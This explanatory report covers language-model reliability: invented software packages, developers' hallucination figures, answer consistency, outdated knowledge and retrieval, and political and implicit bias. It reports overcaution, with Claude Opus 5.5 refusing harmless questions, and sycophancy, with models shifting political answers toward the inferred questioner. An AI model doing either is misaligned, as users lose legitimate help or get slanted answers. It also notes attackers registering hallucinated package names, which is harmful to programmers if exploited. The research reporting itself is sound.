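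*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) analyzes 199,840 responses to programming requests from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the packages the models mentioned, between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) did not exist. However, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of responses with at least one invented package, 2.2%, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the requests. Responses without code contain no invented packages, so they lower the share of responses with errors but don't affect the share of packages that are invented.

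Commercial models have improved little on this error. Churilov repeated a 2024 experiment by Spracklen and colleagues, using the same prompts. The original experiment found an average error rate of 5.2% for commercial models and 3.59% for the best of them. Open-source models averaged 21.7% in that experiment, while DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in Churilov's test, had a rate of 4.8%. None of the five models Churilov tested is among the strongest of late 2026, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning.

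Invented package names pose a real but so far small danger to programmers. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker could reach users of several products with one package. Within six months, real packages existed under about 1% of the invented names, and one of those packages contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

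Churilov corrected the paper's rates downward in November 2026. Earlier versions compared names with old lists of packages, so they counted some newly registered packages as invented. They also treated correct code as wrong when it referred to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. Checking against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

### A developer's own figure

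Developers publish hallucination rates too, usually when they launch a model. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) tracks one such figure through archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. When first posted on 3 September 2026, the announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that afternoon the figures were 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening the original figures were back. Depending on when they read the page, readers would have concluded that Astra hallucinated about a third or about a fifth as often as Sol.

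OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and set-up, and that it had made corrections so that the numbers were its best estimates. That is plausible, and some of the other changes favoured a competitor. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test that awards points against a marking scheme. The test scores the quality of replies, so this doesn't mean that 42% of what the model wrote was false. But when the rate is only 4.2%, a variation of a few points is as large as the rate itself.

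Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the model's system card, the technical document published with it, offers "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how much of a change is due to chance. If the true rate is 4.2%, the measured rate could easily be off by nearly two points in either direction with 500 items, or about half a point with 5,000.

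A buyer also can't rank the products by comparing Astra's 4.2% with the Gemini models' 4% and the similar package rates, because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure comes from an internal test, the Gemini figure covers only questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and the package rates cover names in computer code. Before relying on a developer's rate, a buyer needs to know what counted as an error, out of what total, on how many items, and whether the tested settings match those of the product on sale. According to OpenAI's page, its scores are the highest achieved at any level of reasoning effort, and an ordinary user may not get that level.

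### Right once and right every time

An office that asks a model the same kind of question hundreds of times a week needs it to be right each time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions and asked 18 models each question six times, without giving the models tools.

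On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between the two measures was wider for lower-ranked models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try but only 63.0% on the stricter measure, and 4.4 points of that shortfall came from refusals to answer harmless questions.

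Some drop is unavoidable when one wrong answer fails a whole group. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, a 97.8% success rate would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It scored 92.4% because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time, while it gets the rest right nearly every time. Across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half to questions that it sometimes got right. Kalai and colleagues tried asking twice and comparing the answers as a safeguard. This can expose errors on questions that a model sometimes gets right, but it will often miss errors that the model makes every time.

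A model's answer to one question is also a poor guide to how it will answer similar questions. In most of the groups of four questions where a leading model made a mistake, it failed only one and answered the other three correctly on every run. If an officer tests an assistant on one household's income and gets the right answer, the assistant may still get the next household's wrong.

The wrong answers seldom included a warning. Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to label them, and it found an expression of doubt or an alternative answer in 39% of the failed cases from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second labelling model found fewer such cases, but the order of the three companies was the same. In 8% of wrong answers, the tested model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or had accepted a false assumption in the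 question.

The test overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because it includes only questions that at least one of a group of slightly older models got wrong. On the first question of each group, volunteers working without tools were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody measured how consistent the volunteers were over repeated attempts.

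About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its rate of consistent success rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. The top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on groups without images. An assistant that reads typed case notes is therefore likely to be more consistent than one that reads photographs of payslips.

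### How fast the evidence ages

By the time research on a language model is published, a newer version has nearly always been released. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that evaluated language models. In the 2026 publications, the newest model tested had a median age of 531 days, so a typical paper from late November 2026 would describe a model from June 2025, before GPT-5. Where a successor could be identified, it had already been released in 97% of cases. Gabashvili also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that 94% of 5,343 medical publications had tested models with newer releases available.

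Slow peer review only partly explains why published studies cover outdated models. Of the journal articles that appeared after the release of a successor to the model they studied, 80.6% had reached the journal when the successor was already out. In 2026, the median model age was 228 days for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for review, compared with 569 days for journal articles.

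Newer models are not always better at a given task, as Gabashvili points out, so an old error rate is not always too high. The rate at which commercial models invent packages barely changed in two years. On other tasks, a single release can make a large difference. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's latest model in early September 2026, passed 49.7% of the groups on the strict measure, and Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. The HalluHard results from February 2026 still show that a model can attach a real link to an unsupported claim, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens with the models an agency would buy in December.

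An agency can estimate its own error rate by testing the assistant on real questions from its officers and repeating the test whenever the vendor changes the model. The sample has to be large, because even if 300 randomly chosen questions produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an office that asks 2,000 questions a month would receive about 20 wrong answers.

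## Why do answers go out of date, and does web search fix it?

An assistant that passes an agency's test in September can fail the same test in October, even if the model hasn't changed. For example, when the SNAP income limit rose on 1 October 2026, an answer that had been right for a year became wrong. Web search is the usual remedy and often works, but it can also replace a correct answer with an outdated one.

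### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, but a model's knowledge of a particular fact can end much earlier. Suppose a developer collects web text until the end of November 2026. By then the old limit of $2,888 has had more than a year to spread to county websites, news articles and advice forums, while the new limit of $2,960 is only a few months old. If 900 pages give the old figure and 50 give the new one, a model that learns to predict this text will usually produce the old figure, unless the question points to the later date.

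New collections of training data also include old pages. *Dated Data* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) showed this and introduced a way to measure a model's "effective cutoff" from the probabilities it gives to text of known date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) recounts that effective cutoffs often differed from the official ones for two reasons. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, contains a lot of outdated content, and the software meant to remove duplicates misses many of them. For example, two copies of an old benefits notice with slightly different menus may both stay in the data, so the model is trained on the outdated benefit limit twice.

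That method needs access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. Pęzik and colleagues instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have predicted, such as when the actor Adan Canto died. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the scores suddenly fell. They also asked each model for its cutoff.

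| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reliable knowledge ended ten months before the official cutoff, and the cutoff the model gave when asked was two years before that. An officer therefore learns very little by asking an assistant how current its knowledge is. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the gaps may be different for today's models.

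Claude Sonnet 4's average score drops twice, from 1.25 for events before February 2023 to 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and then to 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops reflect training stages that end at different dates, for instance a large first stage followed by smaller updates with newer text. That can happen, but it probably doesn't explain the first drop. At least eleven models from nine developers have a drop within the same eight days of February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same week. A shared cause seems more likely, such as harder questions after that date or thinner coverage in the web archives they all use. The date of the last drop varies between models and is probably a better guide to when each model's training data ends.

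After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions, while gpt-oss-120b declined only 32%. But many questions contain no sign that the answer may have changed. Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL in manufacturing workers called for action. The answer used higher, outdated US thresholds and didn't mention that 15 had become the EU's limit under rules from February 2024, or that its information might be out of date.

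### Why a confident answer can be outdated

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues studied whether anything inside a model distinguishes facts that have changed since its cutoff, in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). They took 1,342 facts about heads of government, team coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies from Wikidata, a public database that records who held a position and when. From these they wrote 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026, and put them to six open models with 2 to 9 billion weights and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

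The answers were sorted by whether the fact had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026, and by which person the model named. The examples come from Llama 2, which has a cutoff of September 2022.

| Category | Changed since cutoff? | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Chair of the Bank of England, 2014 | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Owner of Dynabook, 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp |
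| Stale recall | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić |

Only the Pennsylvania answer is wrong simply because the world changed after the training data ended. The answers Toshiba and Tuchel were already out of date in September 2022, which fits the idea that older text can outweigh newer text on the same fact. Bilić does not appear in the Wikidata record for that club. The model probably invented that answer, although Elbadry and colleagues caution that a gap in Wikidata would look the same.

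Many systems for catching doubtful answers measure the model's confidence, such as the probability of its words or the agreement between repeated answers. Elbadry and colleagues compared such methods using a standard measure of how often a method ranks a changed fact as more suspect than an unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Eleven methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, so they were close to useless for detecting changed facts.

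These methods fail because a model's confidence depends on how strongly the training text supports an answer. Many articles named Thomas Tuchel as the Paris coach, and later events can't weaken that support because the model's weights stay the same. A filter that flagged the least certain fifth of answers missed 55% of the stale-recall errors. In 31% of those errors, the model's confidence was higher than for a typical correct answer.

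A well-calibrated model becomes overconfident as the facts it learned go out of date. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence, and 90 of the answers are right at its cutoff. If a random 20 of the 100 facts then change, about 72 answers are still right, but the model's confidence remains at 90%.

Elbadry and colleagues had more success with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal values as it begins its answer. They trained it on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, using only questions about years after the cutoff so that the probe could not rely on the year in the question. It scored between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model.

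This is surprising at first, since a model can't contain the name of a coach whom a club hired after the training data ended. Part of the signal may be how often a position changes hands. Elbadry and colleagues tested a formula that uses nothing else:

chance that the fact has changed = 1 − e^(−ρt)

Here ρ is the average number of changes per year before the cutoff, and t is the number of years since. For a club that replaced its coach every two years before the cutoff, ρ is 0.5, and the chance of a change within three years after it is about 78%. On facts with at least one earlier change, the formula scored 0.71 and the probe 0.91. The probe therefore picks up something more than the rate of change, though nobody has established what. A benefits office needs neither for an income limit that changes every 1 October, because it can check the date.

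A system can also use the probe to choose which answers to look up. In a simulation that allowed checks on 20% of the answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the formula and 45% for the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. More than a third of the outdated answers still got through, even though the simulation assumed that every check returned the right answer. The method also requires access to a model's internal values, which customers of commercial assistants don't have. Elbadry and colleagues have not yet tested it on larger models, or on legislation and medical guidelines.

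Asking the model for the date of its information isn't a dependable substitute. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, found that older models, up to GPT-4o, gave a correct answer with a wrong date 21.7% of the time on average. For instance, one model correctly named the king of Sweden but got the start of his reign wrong.

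### When search helps, and when it doesn't happen

Web search can correct an outdated answer if the assistant runs a search, finds a current page and uses its answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026), four open models adopted the answer in an up-to-date document 97% to 100% of the time.

Finding the right page is harder. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which reasoning and web search both fell short. The researchers then gave models summaries of relevant articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best set-up reached 0.90 on an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, up from 0.27 without the summaries. Professional fact-checkers had already done much of the checking, which makes the size of the gain less surprising. But an agency can do similar work for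 its own rules, because its staff know which notice is in force and can put that one in the collection.

Sometimes the assistant doesn't search. Searching takes time and money, so some systems do it only when a signal, usually low confidence, suggests that the model needs help. But low confidence does not reliably identify outdated facts. In another experiment, Elbadry and colleagues used different signals to choose 20% of the questions for a search. Their probe caught an average of 66% of the outdated answers, compared with 34% for the best confidence-based signal. Questions like the one about lead levels are easy to miss because they contain no word such as "current" or "latest". An officer can avoid this problem by telling the assistant to search, and a developer can make the search compulsory for anything that changes on a schedule.

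### When an old page overrides a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped well, but the authorities later withdrew or narrowed that advice. In 2024, the US Supreme Court overturned the 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to federal agencies.

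Ahmed and colleagues tested twelve models on reversals of medical advice without giving them any documents. All twelve answered nearly every question about long-settled reversals correctly. On recent reversals, accuracy fell to 61% for a small Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The recent questions may have been harder for other reasons, but such a consistent pattern suggests that new medical guidance takes time to reach the models. A doctor who relied on one of them would be most at risk of error where the advice had recently changed.

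Ahmed and colleagues then took the questions that a model had answered correctly and added a document with the old recommendation. In medicine, this made a small Llama model abandon 30% of its correct answers and a small Qwen model 37%. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Developers often give assistants this kind of instruction to stop them filling gaps from memory, so an instruction meant to reduce hallucination can make outdated answers more common.

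Larger models were not safer, and Llama 70B gave up 91% of its correct medical answers when given the instruction. Models gave up correct answers least often in software, at 17% to 35%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because each document was a one-line recommendation with a year attached and nothing in the prompt contradicted it. A real search usually returns several pages, some of which may be current.

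The models follow old and new documents equally readily. If a model relied less on documents, old pages would mislead it less often, but new pages would also correct it less often. The model needs to be able to tell when a document no longer applies. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, once with a question date on which the advice was still valid and once with a later date. Changing the date alone had little effect. If the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

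By this measure, the federal SNAP notice is fairly safe because it gives the first and last day on which its limits apply. A county web page that gives only "the limit for a family of three is $2,888" is much riskier. Sorting search results by date helps a little. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests with one current and two outdated documents, a ranking that favoured newer pages cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated page to the top.

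Even official websites contain outdated information. Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026) reports that Stirling Council's website gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers in catered accommodation as £8.86. The correct figure had been £9.95 since June 2025, more than a year earlier. An assistant that found the page could have repeated the old amount. DIGIT reports that chatbots made similar mistakes in a BBC test in early 2025. Microsoft's Copilot drew on out-of-date articles for news about Scottish independence, and ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as the UK's prime minister after he had left office.

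The tests that should catch such errors also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five widely used tests of factual knowledge against the web. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the official answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date. One test still gave China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India would be marked wrong. GPT-4o-mini lost marks this way on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. These figures are approximate, because the automated search for current answers was right only about 90% of the time. An agency that tests its assistant needs to update its answer sheet whenever a rule changes, or it will score outdated answers as correct.

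### Daily tests on UK questions

In October 2026, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which covers the first ten weeks of a project in which its fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. The first phase has 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed matters such as voter ID and asylum support. Full Fact's own staff write the reference answers and score the replies on whether they are accurate, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent from day to day, and balanced on democratic questions.

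Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or did not reflect a change in a policy or figure. Full Fact points out that such errors matter most when the facts affect people's rights or entitlements.

Several chatbots also made mistakes about rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They presented one nation's rule as if it applied across the UK, without the necessary caveats. This could mislead someone about prescription charges, for example, which most working-age adults pay in England but nobody pays in Scotland. Much like an outdated answer, such an answer gives a real rule that a search will confirm, but the rule doesn't apply to the person asking. SNAP presents the same difficulty, because not every state uses the standard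 federal income test.

The title refers to answers that changed from one day to the next. Either a model's random choice of words or a search that returns different pages can cause this, so a single check may miss an error that a user would have seen the day before. Full Fact's 22 questions are too few to give a general error rate, and it chose them partly because they touch on contested subjects. However, they are closer to a caseworker's questions than most benchmarks are, and they test products that people use.

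The officer's question about the woman with two children should therefore include her state and the month of her application. The assistant may still give the wrong limit, but it can compare the state and date with the page it finds, and the officer can check both herself when she opens the link.

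## Where does bias in generated text come from?

The benefits officer's assistant summarised the same file more harshly under one name than under another. Such bias can come from the training text, the answers developers reward, and the language and wording of the question. Much of the best evidence concerns political slant, because researchers can compare a model's answers with the known positions of parties and voters.

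### What the training text contains

People who publish a lot online are not a random sample of the population. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured one resulting imbalance in the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two language models labelled each document in random samples of this data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In the example answers that OLMo 3's developers used for post-training, the ratio was 6.3. The labelling method missed left-leaning news articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

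Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents with the models' own answers in eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare. The more strongly the documents favoured a policy, the more strongly the models usually did too, with an average correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). This doesn't prove that the documents caused the answers. Testing that would require changing the documents and retraining the model.

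A model can also learn a bias that no sentence in its training text states. Apsel and Jones (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that language models learn what words mean from the words that tend to occur near them. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", a model learns to link nursing with women.

### Rejecting a stereotype and still applying it

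A model may dispute the premise of "Are men better at leadership?", an example from the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), but still follow the stereotype in a task that doesn't mention it. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; later version in *PNAS*, 2025) showed this with eight models. GPT-4 did well on existing tests of bias. For example, it correctly answered "not enough info" 98% of the time when a question gave too little information to choose between two people.

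Bai and colleagues then gave the models lists of words and asked them to write one of two names or groups next to each. In one run, GPT-4 had to choose "boy" or "girl" for 14 school subjects. Five of the seven subjects it gave to "boy" were sciences, and five of the seven it gave to "girl" were humanities. The bias score is:

bias = share of sciences among the "boy" subjects + share of humanities among the "girl" subjects − 1

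The score here is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a complete stereotype. GPT-4 scored 1 when it had to choose "black" or "white" for 16 pleasant and unpleasant words. Across the eight models, the tests found 19 of 21 stereotypes.

To see whether such associations affect choices, Bai and colleagues had models invent two people and assign them tasks. For example, a model described Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then decided who should run a workshop on weddings and who should run one on management. The models' choices again followed most of the stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word test.

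The gap probably exists because post-training covers some situations better than others. Developers train models to reject openly prejudiced statements, and a question about whether men lead better resembles those examples. Associations from pretraining can still determine the answer when a request looks different, such as one to assign two workshops. Each assignment is harmless by itself, so there is no obvious stereotype to reject. Bai and colleagues designed their tests with this possibility in mind, but they did not examine the models' internal workings.

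Later work suggests that reasoning before answering can reduce the problem in some models. Apsel and Jones repeated 15 of the word tests with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning. OpenAI's average score fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but this compared two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed.

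Reasoning did not similarly weaken associations for neutral words such as "cause", which has a negative association because it often appears near words like "damage". A plausible explanation is that the Claude and OpenAI models recognise a social stereotype while reasoning and then apply what post-training taught them about it. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word associations when asked whether it could be wrong. However, an officer would have to suspect a summary before asking that question about it.

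### Group statistics and individual people

Some associations reflect real differences between groups, and a model that reports such a difference accurately is not biased. Suppose 20% of the clients in one group report changes late, compared with 10% in another. A model should give those figures when asked. But if it describes applicants from the first group as unreliable because of them, it will be wrong about four out of five. It will also have ignored better evidence, which is the record in each applicant's file of what that person did.

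The associations in a model may not match the real figures, because they reflect how often people write about something, and people write more about crimes than about uneventful days. "Not enough info" is the right answer when nothing is known about the individual, but the word and workshop tests did not offer that option, which makes them harsh tests. However, a model writing a case summary must also choose words to describe every applicant. Experiments in hiring, medicine and justice examine how such choices affect people.

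### Raters and written rules

In post-training, developers often build a second program, called a reward model, that predicts which answers human raters will prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score well, so a preference that many raters share can affect everything the assistant writes. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that publicly available reward models leaned left, and that larger ones leaned further. Reward models they trained on datasets meant to teach truthfulness also tended to lean left, and they ask whether such datasets represent truth well.

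Developers also write rules for political topics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company rewards in training, such as answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test based on the company's published rules for model behaviour, so a model can do well on it and still seem slanted to someone who would have written different rules.

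Researchers disagree about how much of the slant post-training adds. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) attributes the slant mainly to this stage, but Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 already leaned left before post-training. Both positions are uncertain because base models follow instructions poorly and answer political questions erratically.

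### The language of the question

For *Clash of Languages* (2026), Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues asked 11 models to write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination, they collected passages that were for a position, against it or neutral, then used a small classifier to place the neutral ones between the two sides. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, and the choice of model for only 12%. The direction of a language's effect depended on the topic, so no language was consistently more conservative or more liberal.

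All the models received the same translated phrases, so a slightly loaded translation could explain part of this effect. The patterns were also small compared with the effect of wording. About 88% of the total variation was between differently worded prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, had models vote yes or no on 48 Swiss national referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh, using the government's official texts instead of home-made translations. GPT-5.4 was consistent across the four languages 98% of the time, and Mistral's model only 50%. A benefits office that serves people in several languages would have to test its assistant in each of them.

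### A narrower range of answers

Even a model that has learned the range of opinion in its training text may not reproduce it. Suppose 60% of the text on a policy supports it and 40% opposes it. A model that always gives the most likely answer will support the policy every time. Rewarding a model for the answers that most raters prefer can have a similar effect. These effects may help explain why GPT-4 followed the racial stereotype for all 16 words, a more extreme result than Bai and colleagues would expect from people.

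Models from different companies also give similar answers. When Barmettler gave models a Swiss election questionnaire, 19 leading ones agreed with each other more (92.3% on average) than members of parliament from the same party did (88.6%). The method may exaggerate this, because Barmettler switched off the random choice between tokens. Small differences also lower the agreement score only slightly, so a shared tendency to answer "rather yes" instead of "yes" would raise it. Still, an officer who checks one assistant's answer with another company's assistant may not be getting an independent opinion.

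### Measuring political slant

Questionnaires usually place models left of centre. Barmettler's placed all 66 models tested to the left relative to the Swiss parliament. On Swiss referendums, however, the eight leading models he compared agreed most with centrist and centre-right parties. Barmettler concludes that answers to abstract questions don't predict how models judge concrete proposals. Another possible explanation is that the models had memorised the results, since the votes took place between 2021 and 2026 and GPT-5.4 matched the national result in 47 of 48.

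A model's answers to a political questionnaire also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. By default, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

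Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models answer by default as if the questioner leaned left. When asked which answer the default questioner wanted, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time. Such self-reports are weak evidence, and a model could also interpret "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. But a model whose answers change this much with the questioner's stated politics has no single political position for a questionnaire to measure.

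In ordinary use, the effect of the user's politics seems much smaller. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts questions about the election just before the November midterms. In preliminary results, turning on ChatGPT's memory of past conversations moved answers 0.1 standard deviations towards the user's party. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers.

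Readers' ratings measure how an answer comes across to people on each side of an issue. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans stated their position on issues such as abortion and gun control, then rated answers without knowing which model wrote them. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Liberal side | Conservative side |
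|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4, told to present both sides | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Grok's default answers were the most even, but neither side liked them much. Telling GPT-5.4 to give each side a paragraph almost closed the gap, with little loss of liberal approval. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a similar result from Andrew Hall and two co-authors, who found that users see a left-leaning slant in popular models and that a small change to the prompt makes many of these models more neutral.

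Developers tend to test for political bias with paired prompts or prompts written from several political angles. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as requests for essays for and against a policy. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six, to grade whether the two replies in each pair were equally helpful. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The models ran with different settings, so small differences in score mean little.

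The choice of judge also affects the results. Amayuelas and colleagues graded 12,318 opposing pairs with three judges, which rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of them as even-handed. That range is wider than the gap between most of the models in Anthropic's test. The judges agreed that uneven pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance ran in the same direction for all 11 models.

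OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 questions, some neutral and some angrily liberal or conservative. In October 2025, it reported that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, and that angry liberal questions biased the answers most. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. Because that total includes responses such as recipes and computer code, readers can infer little from it about bias in answers to political questions.

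These results can differ without contradicting each other, because a model may write equally good essays for both sides on request yet lean left when a user asks an open question. Researchers in Sweden gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 election issues. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the texts favoured no single party, but Grok's deviated on migration, crime and gender. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some earlier studies place Grok with the left-leaning majority, while another found it the only right-leaning model of eight.

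### What counts as neutral?

Each method assumes its own standard of neutrality. A questionnaire compares a model's answers with the midpoint of a scale or of a parliament, and paired prompts test whether the model helps both sides equally. Stray and colleagues propose a standard based on approval. They first discard any answer if another answer gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

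Hagendorff rejects the search for neutrality, arguing that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. An honest model will contradict people who deny climate change or the value of vaccines, and he says such denial is more common on the far right. He also argues that avoiding harm and treating people fairly are mainly left-wing priorities, and that developers leave out conservative values such as loyalty and respect for authority.

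The argument from honesty is sound for questions that evidence can settle. If a model disagrees with one side about vaccines because of the evidence, its answer isn't biased. But accuracy cannot explain the lean that Stray and colleagues found, because they chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Accuracy also can't easily explain why a model's answers move right when the user is a Republican.

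One objection to the argument from harmlessness is that it builds in the author's own politics. Hagendorff counts inequality, military spending and carbon emissions against right-wing governments, but gives no comparable list of harms that conservatives attribute to the left. He also describes conservatives as more rigid thinkers and calls some of the views that a less left-leaning model would accommodate "morally regressive". Someone who weighed the harms differently could use the same reasoning to conclude that a harmless model must lean right. His claim about missing values is also too broad, since the traits Anthropic has used in training since early 2024 have included respect for traditional values and institutions alongside progressive views.

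Approval is also a limited standard, because people who believe something false may dislike an accurate answer. Many political questions mix facts and values. If someone asks whether to cut food benefits because they discourage work, a model's answer should include the evidence on whether they do, even if one side dislikes it. The decision also depends on values, and on those the answer can include the case for each side.

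## Do models judge people differently by race, sex or dialect?

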